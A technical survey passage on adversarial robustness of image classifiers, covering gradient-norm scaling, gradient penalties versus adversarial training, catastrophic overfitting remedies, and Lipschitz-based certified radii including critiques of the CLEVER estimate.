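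The norm of the loss gradient still separates robust from ordinary models when the difference is large. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the gradient's l_1 norm on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, and 37 for an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained model, the average was 11 on images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack and 76 on those that did not.

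The same data show that a small gradient can be misleading. An ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, withstood the PGD attack on only 0.25% of the images, and its average gradient norm on these was 0.03. AutoAttack fooled the model on every image, including these. PGD probably failed on them because the model was so confident that the loss gradient had nearly vanished.

### Why larger images can be more vulnerable

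Simon-Gabriel and colleagues study how the dual norm changes with the number of inputs. They define adversarial vulnerability as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class, and they use the average rise in the loss as a differentiable substitute. In Lemma 2, they apply the duality rule to the loss.

To compare image sizes fairly, they use the scaling rule described earlier, epsilon_p = epsilon_infinity·d^(1/p). If the gradient's entries have typical size s, its l_q norm is about s·d^(1/q). The rise in the loss is then about

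epsilon_infinity · d^(1/p) · s · d^(1/q) = epsilon_infinity · s · d

The exponents add to one, so the result is the same for every p. Larger images are more vulnerable than small ones unless s shrinks like 1/d.

At the start of training, s shrinks only like 1/√d. Consider a single neuron connected to all d inputs. Programmers usually draw its starting weights at random with variance 1/d, so that its output stays on the same scale however many inputs it has. The typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the effect of an attack grows like √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the smaller weights. (Under an l_1 budget the largest weight matters, and with normally distributed weights this adds a slowly growing factor of about √(2 log d).)

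Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The derivative of a score with respect to one input is a sum over all paths from that input to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. The theorem assumes that the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of connections entering the neuron, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights leaving the same neuron are uncorrelated. It also assumes that half of the ReLUs are off, regardless of the weights.

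Under these assumptions, the cross terms between paths average to zero. The expected square of a path's contribution is, up to a constant, the product of 1/(number of incoming connections) over the neurons on the path. This product is also the probability of taking that path on a random walk backward from the score to the inputs. The probabilities of all paths sum to 1, so the typical l_2 norm of the gradient depends neither on d nor on how the layers are connected. If the walk is equally likely to end at every input, each gradient entry has a typical size of 1/√d, as for the single neuron. The theorem covers convolutional networks but not residual ones, which add a layer's input to its output.

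An attack can fail even when the gradient at the input is large, because the gradient could shrink along the way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) rules this out for random convolutional networks with two classes. It shows that, with high probability, the output is at most a constant a in absolute value, the l_2 norm of its gradient is at least a constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to reverse its sign. A single step also works, by a slightly longer argument.

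The required l_2 distance does not grow with the number of inputs d, whereas the l_2 norm of the image grows like √d. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not increase much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLUs.

Both theorems describe networks with random weights, so whether trained networks behave the same way has to be tested. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained a network on each size, with the same number of weights and several strengths of adversarial training. With weak adversarial training, the average l_1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √d, which increases eightfold between the smallest and the largest images. Vulnerability also grew, although accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. The attack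 changed each value by 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a color step, so the first-order approximation probably held.

The enlarged images contain no new information. A network could average each block of 64 copies of a pixel and classify the original image, which would divide each gradient entry by 64 and leave the l_1 norm unchanged. Ordinary training did not produce such a network, but strong adversarial training nearly eliminated the dependence on image size. Shrinking images before classifying them is not a good solution when the larger images contain additional detail. On 12 classes of ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness at full size than on smaller copies.

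Gradient norms also have to be measured on images not used in training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Late in training, small gains in accuracy came with large increases in vulnerability.

### Are l_1 and l_2 penalties interchangeable?

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the penalty equivalence. They trained small convolutional networks with l_1 and l_2 gradient penalties, with single-step adversarial training under l_infinity and l_2 budgets, and with seven-step PGD training. They also tried a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalizes differences between the gradients of class scores. They varied the strength of each method and attacked every network with PGD, using a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range.

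Each penalty gave nearly the same accuracy, gradient norms and vulnerability as adversarial training with the corresponding budget. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on its average gradient norm, whichever method had produced it. This is good evidence for the first-order theory at small budgets. But a budget of 0.5% is about 1.3 color steps, a sixth of the usual 8, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the equivalence holds at 8 steps.

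The l_1 and l_2 penalties also did almost equally well. This surprised Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, because their derivation shows only that training with one norm helps against attacks in the same norm. The penalties performed similarly because the average l_1 and l_2 norms of the loss gradients were almost exactly proportional across all their networks, as expected if the gradient entries were uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. When the norms are proportional, lowering one lowers the other by the same proportion, and the penalties differ only in scale.

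The l_1 and l_2 norms are no longer roughly proportional when some gradients are much more uneven than others. The example gradient (3, −4, 0, 12) and the gradient (6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5) both have an l_2 norm of 13, so an l_2 penalty treats them alike. Their l_1 norms are 19 and 26, so an l_1 penalty favors the uneven gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) argues that l_infinity adversarial training generally favors uneven gradients because it acts as an average l_1 penalty on the gradient and pushes many entries toward zero, much as an l_1 penalty on the weights does in linear regression. Training can therefore break the proportionality that made the two penalties interchangeable.

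Results for models trained with the usual budgets don't support the idea that protection carries over between norms. In the l_1 attacks on CIFAR-10 models described earlier, the model that Carmon and colleagues trained against l_infinity perturbations kept far less accuracy than the one trained against l_1 perturbations, even though the l_1 budget was only an eighth of what the scaling rule matches to 8/255. The two models differ in more than their training norm, but duality may explain the gap. An l_1 attacker exploits the largest gradient entry, and the l_1 penalty associated with l_infinity training can leave a few entries large if it makes the others small.

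### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large problems. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed this with a simple l_1 penalty on clean images. They fine-tuned a Swin transformer to minimize

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·epsilon·||gradient of L at x||_1

with epsilon = 4/255. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order derivation gives. The comparison model used three-step PGD training with the same epsilon. Accuracies are in percent:

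| AutoAttack budget (l_infinity) | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.78 | 77.20 |
| 1/255 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| 2/255 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| 4/255 | 51.58 | 56.12 |

The penalty needed five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training, and took 63% as long. The difference in robust accuracy grows with the budget, as expected if curvature causes it. However, both models were trained with a budget of 4/255, and adversarial training might do better at 1/255 or 2/255 if it were trained with those budgets.

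The activation function was decisive. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no corner, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. With ReLUs, the penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robust accuracy. A likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when an input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off, so a small gradient at the training image is weak evidence of a small gradient nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues may have avoided this problem with their ReLU networks because their attacks were about a third as large.

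### Adversarial training and operator norms

The penalty so far has used only the gradient of the loss, whereas Roth and colleagues consider all the class scores together. The gradients of the scores are the rows of the Jacobian J. Its (p, r) operator norm is the largest l_r norm of J·delta over all perturbations delta with l_p norm 1. For r = infinity, this is the largest dual norm of any row, because the l_infinity norm of J·delta is the size of the largest change in any score. For other values of r, the operator norm also depends on how far a single perturbation can move several scores together.

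The margins over B and C in the example have gradients (3, −4, 0, 12) and (5, 5, 5, 5). The matrix with these rows has a (2, infinity) norm of 13, the larger of the two l_2 norms. Its (2, 2) norm, or spectral norm, is higher, at 14.1, because some perturbations change both margins substantially. An attacker needs to make only one margin negative, so the spectral norm can overstate vulnerability.

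Roth and colleagues prove that PGD-based adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the (p, r) operator norm of J, as computed by an iterative procedure, under these conditions:

- The attack maximizes the l_r distance between the clean and the attacked scores.
- No ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the l_p ball around the input, so the network is exactly linear there.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient.
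- Both p and r are 1, 2 or infinity.

For p = r = 2, the procedure is the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value of a matrix. It multiplies a perturbation by J, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. For other norms, the rescaling uses the steepest-ascent formula. The procedure doesn't always find the true maximum, since computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard for some pairs of norms, including (infinity, 2).

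In practice, adversarial training meets none of the first three conditions exactly, because it usually maximizes cross-entropy, takes short steps and crosses many ReLU boundaries. The equivalence may still hold approximately because adversarial training makes networks more linear. Roth and colleagues found that J was a good approximation throughout the perturbation budget used in training for adversarially trained networks, but not for ordinary ones.

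They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with an explicit penalty on the spectral norm of J at the training images. At equal clean accuracy, these networks were as robust to ten-step attacks as adversarially trained ones. A penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights hardly improved robustness. That penalty controls a bound over all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like images.

Roth and colleagues conclude that input-gradient penalties and single-step training can't protect well against many-step attacks, because a single gradient is only one iteration of the power method. The argument is convincing for attacks on the distance between score vectors. But for a linear model under a margin loss, one gradient gives the exact worst perturbation, so the number of steps matters only if there is curvature. The ImageNet results also show that a gradient penalty can provide most of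 the protection when the network is smooth.

The dominant directions of J can still be useful for training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) finds seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space whose removal from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the effect. Removing seven random directions changed almost nothing. A penalty on the sensitive directions replaces the attack during training and takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. At large budgets, many-step training remained substantially better.

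### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly. The model remains robust to the single-step attack, but its accuracy under many-step attacks drops to almost zero. Eric Wong and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it catastrophic overfitting.

The penalty equivalence helps to explain why it is possible. Suppose that, at a distance t along the attack direction, the loss has risen by

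s·t − s·t²/epsilon

The loss initially rises with slope s, but at t = epsilon it has not risen above its starting value, whatever s is, so training on examples at that distance does not reduce s. An attacker who stops halfway still raises the loss by s·epsilon/4. A gradient penalty would reduce s directly, which may be why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not need the random starting points that often stabilize single-step training.

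In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed that a failed network trained with a budget of 8/255 was accurate under the fast gradient sign method at some attack sizes, such as 6/255, but not at others, such as 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Catastrophic overfitting happens quickly and is hard to notice. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0. After the collapse, the network still had 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack, so short attacks can miss the failure.

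Researchers explain the collapse in several ways:

- Pan attributes it to weight drift. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robust accuracy, so training had little reason to reverse the drift.
- Mehouachi and Jabari attribute it to uneven gradients. The effective number of inputs, (||g||_1/||g||_2)², drops sharply at the collapse, and the sign vector then points further away from the gradient.
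- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training examples have a lower loss after the attack than before it, and that these appear before the collapse.
- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares single-step perturbations to the trigger of a backdoor, a pattern that a network learns to respond to in a fixed way.

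These accounts are compatible, because a curved loss can produce both misleading attack directions and examples whose loss falls under attack. Mehouachi and Jabari's measurements show that gradients become uneven at the same time as the collapse, but this doesn't establish that the unevenness causes it. If the gradients do become uneven, this is also a clear case of the l_1 and l_2 norms no longer being proportional.

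### Changing the step, the norm or the loss

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size to the curvature. Let g be the loss gradient before the attack step and g′ the gradient after it. The method computes

v = (sign(g) · g′) / ||g||_1

The denominator is the slope of the loss along the sign direction at the start of the step, so v is the ratio of the final slope to the initial slope. If the loss is quadratic along a step of size a, it peaks at a/(1 − v). In the example above, v is −1 for a step of epsilon, which correctly puts the peak at epsilon/2. SORA averages v over batches and draws random step sizes up to the estimated peak. Training already computes both gradients, so using them adds almost no computation. The cosine between the gradients also serves as a warning, since in one run it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under the two attacks visibly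 diverged.

Mehouachi and Jabari change the norm instead. They train with single steps under an l_p budget, and the steepest-ascent formula gives the perturbation. With p fixed at 32 or more, CIFAR-10 networks were more robust at first but eventually collapsed. With p at 2 or 4, training was stable but accuracy under 50-step PGD reached only 20–40%. The adaptive version therefore chooses p separately for each image, through its conjugate exponent:

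q = 1 + (tau·√d·||g||_2/||g||_1 − 1) / ΔH

Here tau is the desired cosine between the perturbation and the gradient. The entropy gap, ΔH, measures how unevenly the l_1 norm is spread over the gradient's entries. If rho_i is entry i's share of the l_1 norm, ΔH is the unweighted average of −log rho_i minus the average weighted by the shares. The parameter beta is the fraction of the angle between the sign vector and the gradient that the attack should remove. For g = (3, −4, 1, 12) and beta = 0.1, the angle should fall from 40 to 36 degrees, and the formula gives p ≈ 13.

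On ImageNet, the method had the highest robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. The table gives accuracy in percent under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM add random noise before the step.

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21 | 25.86 | 0.08 |
| RS-FGSM | 36.86 | 25.12 | 16.49 |
| N-FGSM | 38.07 | 26.28 | 17.12 |
| Adaptive l_p | 37.94 | 28.35 | 19.79 |

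The remedy works, but part of the benefit may come from weaker training attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari keep epsilon fixed, so the l_p ball shrinks as p falls. On CIFAR-10, the longest perturbation at p = 4 has only 13% of the sign vector's l_2 length. Their initial observation, that l_2 training does not collapse, has the same problem. That training used an l_2 budget of 32/255, or 0.125, while an l_infinity budget of 8/255 allows l_2 changes of up to 1.74.

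In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee keep the attack and change the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its second derivative in any direction is at most 1/2. If the attack changes the vector of scores by Δf, then

attacked loss ≤ clean loss + Δf · (gradient of the loss with respect to the scores) + ||Δf||_2²/4

For a small sign perturbation, the middle term is approximately epsilon times the l_1 norm of the input gradient, which is the familiar penalty. The last term accounts for the curvature of cross-entropy that the penalty leaves out. If the attack in the four-coordinate example changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, the bound is 0.072 + 0.131 + 0.451 = 0.654. The true loss of 0.403 lies between the first-order estimate of 0.203 and this bound.

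You and Lee added the bound to existing training methods for CIFAR-10, with an l_infinity budget of 8/255. FGSM-CKPT tries several step sizes, and FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations saved from earlier epochs. Accuracies are in percent, without and with the bound:

| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 81.21 → 80.76 | 45.17 → 47.00 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02 → 87.63 | 37.22 → 41.53 |
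| FGSM-PGI | 81.48 → 80.45 | 48.41 → 48.35 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32 → 71.13 | 43.34 → 38.48 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53 → 80.24 | 48.33 → 49.91 |

A variant that gradually returns to the usual loss during training generally lost less clean accuracy but also gained less robustness. The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so it can't make up for a bad attack. This explains the poor result with FGSM-RS, according to You and Lee, as its attacks are often misleading.

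Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and reset the network to it whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls too far below its best value. Resetting doesn't fix plain single-step training, because the average drifts there too. Pan therefore also penalizes differences between the clean and the attacked scores, including the squared difference in You and Lee's bound. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack then averaged 50.45%. On CIFAR-100 it was 27.15%, slightly above that of a many-step method that took about twice as long to train.

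## Certified radii from bounds on the gradient

A certificate for an input gives a radius and proves that no perturbation smaller than that radius changes the model's prediction. Gradient penalties and adversarial training can make a model harder to attack, but they don't provide such a proof. For a linear model, the radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so a proof needs a bound on the gradient at every point the perturbation can reach.

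Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. A model may have a large certified radius around an image that it confidently misclassifies. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least epsilon.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Suppose that changing a single input by t changes the margin to

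2.6 − t − 60t²

The margin reaches zero at t = 0.2, but extrapolating linearly from its slope of −1 at t = 0 puts the decision boundary at t = 2.6, thirteen times farther away. If the margin were 2.6 − 65t², the boundary would still be at t = 0.2, but the gradient at the input would be zero and the estimated distance infinite.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which disappears within an l_2 distance of about 0.07, so the margin falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. Another network, built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, has a margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but has a certified radius of 0.24. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, warn that the size of the gradient at the input gives a false sense of security, and they look for upper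 bounds on the gradient instead.

### The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm

Let F be a continuously differentiable function on an open convex set S of inputs. Its Lipschitz constant for l_p changes is the smallest L for which

|F(y) − F(x)| ≤ L · ||y − x||_p for all x and y in S

This constant equals the supremum of the gradient's l_q norm over S. The proof has two halves.

To see that L is no larger than the supremum, move from x to y in a straight line. The total change in F is the integral of its rate of change along the way:

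F(y) − F(x) = integral from 0 to 1 of (gradient of F at x + t(y − x)) · (y − x) dt

By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is at most the gradient's l_q norm at that point times ||y − x||_p. Replacing the gradient norm by its supremum gives the bound.

To see that L is no smaller, let v be the steepest-ascent direction at any point z in S, with l_p norm 1. As h shrinks to zero, (F(z + h·v) − F(z))/h approaches the l_q norm of the gradient at z, so a constant below that norm would fail for some pair of points close to z.

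The first half needs the line segment from x to y to lie in S, which is why Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, require S to be convex for the equality. For a non-convex S, the equality can fail. For example, let S be the part of the plane at least 1 from the origin, cut along one ray from the origin, and let F be the angle around the origin. The l_2 norm of the gradient of F is at most 1, but two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their angles differ by almost 2π. This is not a problem for perturbation budgets, because l_p balls, boxes and their intersections are all convex.

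### Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem

Hein and Andriushchenko used the same argument to certify individual predictions. Let c be the predicted class at x, and let m_j = f_c − f_j be the margin over a rival class j. Choose a search radius R, and let G_j(R) be the largest l_q norm that the gradient of m_j has anywhere in the l_p ball of radius R around x. If the scores are continuously differentiable, no perturbation with an l_p norm below

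min( R, smallest value of m_j(x)/G_j(R) over all rivals j )

changes the prediction. One may choose the R that makes this number largest.

For the proof, suppose that a perturbation delta with norm at most R lets rival j catch up, so that m_j(x + delta) ≤ 0. The margin has then fallen by at least m_j(x). Integrating its gradient along the line from x to x + delta and applying Hölder's inequality gives

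m_j(x) ≤ ||delta||_p · (integral from 0 to 1 of ||gradient of m_j at x + t·delta||_q dt) ≤ ||delta||_p · G_j(R)

So the norm of delta must be at least m_j(x)/G_j(R). The cap at R is necessary because G_j(R) bounds the gradient only inside the ball, and a longer perturbation could reach steeper regions.

In the curved example above, the slope within a distance R of the input is at most 1 + 120R. With R = 1, this bound is 121, which gives a certified radius of only 0.021. With R = 0.05, the margin divided by the slope bound is 0.37, but the certified radius cannot exceed R, so it is 0.05. The certified radius is largest when R equals the margin divided by the slope bound, at R ≈ 0.143. This is less than the true distance of 0.2 because the theorem applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, although the path starts with a slope of only 1.

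The gradient at the input becomes useful again if one can also bound how fast it changes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, do this for twice-differentiable scores. Let b be the l_q norm of the margin's gradient at x, and let a be the largest operator norm, from l_p to l_q, of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball. Then

m(x + delta) ≥ m(x) − b·||delta||_p − (a/2)·||delta||_p²

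and the certified radius is (−b + √(b² + 2a·m(x)))/a, again capped at R. In the curved example, b = 1 and a = 120, so the radius is (−1 + 25)/120 = 0.2, which is exact. For a network, though, a bound on the second derivatives may be harder to obtain than a bound on the gradient.

### Local and global bounds

A bound on the gradient over all possible inputs also gives a certificate, with no cap on the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko argue against relying on such a global bound because an ideal classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its global Lipschitz constant describes only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds suggested in earlier work.

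Some of that factor may come from how the global bounds were computed. For a conventionally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper bound on the global constant that was about 40 times the largest gradient norm they could find anywhere. That norm was only 1.13 times the largest they could find near each image, so most of the looseness for this network came from the computation. DeepFool still needed a perturbation 1.82 times the radius given by the largest nearby gradient. These ratios are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest point.

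### Linear classifiers

The theorem is exact for linear classifiers. Their gradient is the same everywhere, so R can be arbitrarily large, and the certified radius is the smallest ratio of the margin to the dual norm of its gradient over all rival classes. A perturbation of that size in the steepest direction reaches the decision boundary, so no larger radius would be valid.

In the four-coordinate example, the certified radii therefore equal the distances to the boundary found earlier: 0.137 for l_infinity perturbations, 0.2 for l_2 and 0.217 for l_1. A perturbation whose size equals the certified radius can make the two classes tie.

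Hein and Andriushchenko note that one can account for a box constraint by taking the largest gradient over only the part of the ball inside the box. This can increase the certified radius when the gradient varies, but not for a linear model, whose gradient is constant. At the input x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1), the l_1 certificate remains 0.217, although an attacker who must stay in the box needs a change of 0.45. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore solve the box-constrained problem directly for linear models.

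### Safe and unsafe mistakes

Suppose a developer divides the margin by the l_2 norm of the gradient and reports the result, 0.2, as an l_infinity radius. Without a box constraint, the perturbation

0.14 · (−1, 1, 0, −1)

has an l_infinity norm of only 0.14. It lowers the margin by 0.14 × 19 = 2.66, to −0.06, and the model predicts B. The "certificate" is false.

A vector's l_r norm never increases as r grows. An exponent r above q therefore gives a gradient norm that is at most the dual norm, and dividing by it can make the radius too large. An exponent below q gives a norm at least as large as the dual norm, so the radius is safe but may be smaller than necessary. For example, dividing by the l_1 norm gives a valid l_2 radius of 0.137, although 0.2 is also valid.

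The second-order theorem in *On Extensions of CLEVER* contains this mistake. It defines b as the gradient's l_p norm, but its proof uses the l_q norm. For the linear example with an l_infinity budget, the printed definition gives b = 12 instead of 19, and a radius of 0.217. Weng and colleagues tested only p = 2, where the two norms are the same, so their results are unaffected.

The gradient bound must also hold over the whole set of allowed perturbations. The perturbation above has an l_2 norm of about 0.24, so it lies outside the l_2 ball of radius 0.2. A developer who certifies l_infinity perturbations of size 0.2 but bounds the gradient only in that l_2 ball would miss this perturbation, even with the correct gradient norm.

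### A certificate from the whole score vector

Many certified networks come with one Lipschitz constant for all their scores together. Let L be a constant for which

||f(x + delta) − f(x)||_p ≤ L · ||delta||_p

for every perturbation. The prediction then can't change as long as ||delta||_p is below

margin / (2^(1/q) · L)

where the margin is over the closest rival. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the l_2 case, and Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, extend it to other l_p norms.

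Luo and colleagues derive the factor by applying Hölder's inequality a second time, to the scores. The margin over j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector u that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. If a perturbation changes the scores by Δf, the margin changes by u · Δf, which is at most ||u||_q·||Δf||_p in absolute value. Since u has two entries of size 1, its l_q norm is 2^(1/q), so the factor is 2 when p = ∞, √2 when p = 2 and 1 when p = 1. In the worst case, the correct score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount.

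Bounding the gradient of each margin directly never gives a smaller radius. How much is lost by using L instead depends on how the scores move together. The linear example specifies only the difference between the scores of A and B, so different models can share it:

| Scores | l_infinity radius from L | l_infinity radius from the margin |
|---|---|---|
| A = m/2, B = −m/2 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| A = m, B = 0 | 0.068 | 0.137 |
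| A = m/2 + 100·x_3, B = −m/2 + 100·x_3 | 0.012 | 0.137 |

All three models make the same prediction for every input. In the last one, the term 100·x_3 changes both scores equally, so it can't affect the prediction, but it raises L from 9.5 to 109.5. Subtracting one score from the other before computing the gradient cancels this term.

Tsuzuku and colleagues recover part of this cancellation with little computation. The last layer usually computes the score of each class i as the inner product of a weight vector w_i with the outputs of the previous layer. If L′ is an l_2 Lipschitz constant for the network before the last layer, the margin over i changes at a rate of at most L′·||w_c − w_i||_2. Any weights that the two classes share cancel in this difference. If L is L′ times the spectral norm of the last layer, the resulting radius is at least as large as the one based on √2·L.

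The vector certificate is also convenient for training. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a radius r to certify and add √2·r·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. An example then counts as correctly classified in the loss only if its margin is large enough to certify r.

Using a separate network for each class changes the margin needed to certify a radius of epsilon. If each score has an l_2 Lipschitz constant of 1, two scores can each move by epsilon in opposite directions, so the margin must exceed 2·epsilon. If the score vector as a whole has a constant of 1, the margin only needs to exceed √2·epsilon. Li and colleagues compared both kinds of model on CIFAR-10 with an l_2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Qian and Wegman had trained the models with separate networks. The table gives accuracies in percent.

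| Model | No attack | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, convolutional | 72.16 | 64.12 | 58.26 |
| Li and colleagues, fully connected | 62.60 | 50.05 | 49.97 |
| Qian and Wegman, model 3 | 79.15 | 72.07 | 44.46 |
| Qian and Wegman, model 4 | 77.15 | 71.89 | 31.41 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the fully connected network, the two are almost equal, so the certificate misses hardly any robust images. Qian and Wegman's model 3 withstood PGD on more images than either of Li and colleagues' networks but had a lower certified accuracy. It may be the most robust of the four, but the certificate is too loose to prove it. Qian and Wegman designed their models to withstand attacks at larger budgets, not for certification.

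### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate for one norm also gives certificates for the others, because each l_p ball lies inside a large enough ball of any other norm. If every entry of delta is at most r in absolute value, its l_2 norm is at most r·√d. A certified l_2 radius divided by √d is therefore a certified l_infinity radius.

On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55.4, an l_2 radius of 36/255 becomes an l_infinity radius of about 0.65/255. Any two different images stored with 8 bits per color value differ by at least 1/255 in at least one value, so the converted certificate covers no 8-bit image other than the original. Certifying the usual l_infinity budget of 8/255 this way would take an l_2 radius of 1.74, more than twelve times the original 36/255.

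In the other direction, no division is needed. The l_2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its l_1 norm, so an l_2 radius is also a valid l_1 radius. Likewise, an l_infinity radius is valid for l_2 and l_1. In general, a radius for l_s perturbations is also valid for l_p perturbations when p < s, but must be divided by d^(1/s − 1/p) when p > s.

Converted radii are usually too small. In the example, converting the l_2 radius of 0.2 gives an l_infinity radius of 0.2/√4 = 0.1, while using the gradient's l_1 norm gives 0.137. Dividing by √d is equivalent to replacing the l_1 norm of 19 with its upper bound of 26. The gap is largest when a single entry dominates the gradient.

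### CLEVER and the problem of estimated bounds

The largest gradient norm in a ball is hard to compute for a large network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate it by sampling. Their method, CLEVER, works as follows for one image and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the l_p ball of radius 5 around the image. Compute the l_q norm of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
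2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the natural choice for a quantity with an upper limit. In statistical tests, it fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images.

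But a good fit can miss a small steep region that no sample reached. Uniform sampling also rarely tests points near the image. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, fewer than one in ten trillion points lie within 99% of the ball's radius, so practically every sample is about 5 away from the image. The l_2 attacks of Carlini and Wagner changed the predictions of the four CIFAR-10 networks in the study at average distances between 0.16 and 0.29.

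Some of the scores were too high. Weng and colleagues compared them with the sizes of the adversarial perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on ImageNet photographs. For the Inception-v3 network, with the least likely class as the target, the l_2 score exceeded the size of a successful perturbation on 25% of the images. For two other networks the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small for Inception-v3, but a certified radius cannot exceed the size of a successful perturbation by any amount.

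Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." To show how badly the estimate can fail, Goodfellow rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an undefended network. The network remains about as easy to fool, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and gives the same estimate as it would for a constant network.

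A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant and so arguably falls outside the theory, which is why Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance that a sample lands on one arbitrarily small. With a single input and ramps that cover one ten-billionth of its range, the chance that any of 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 1 in 20,000. A true bound on the gradient would have to include the ramps, so it would give a valid radius, but one too small to be of much use.

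Rounding in computer arithmetic can cause the same problem by accident. A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close enough to either end, the computer may round the unit's derivative to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether a high score means that the model is robust or that the estimate has failed.

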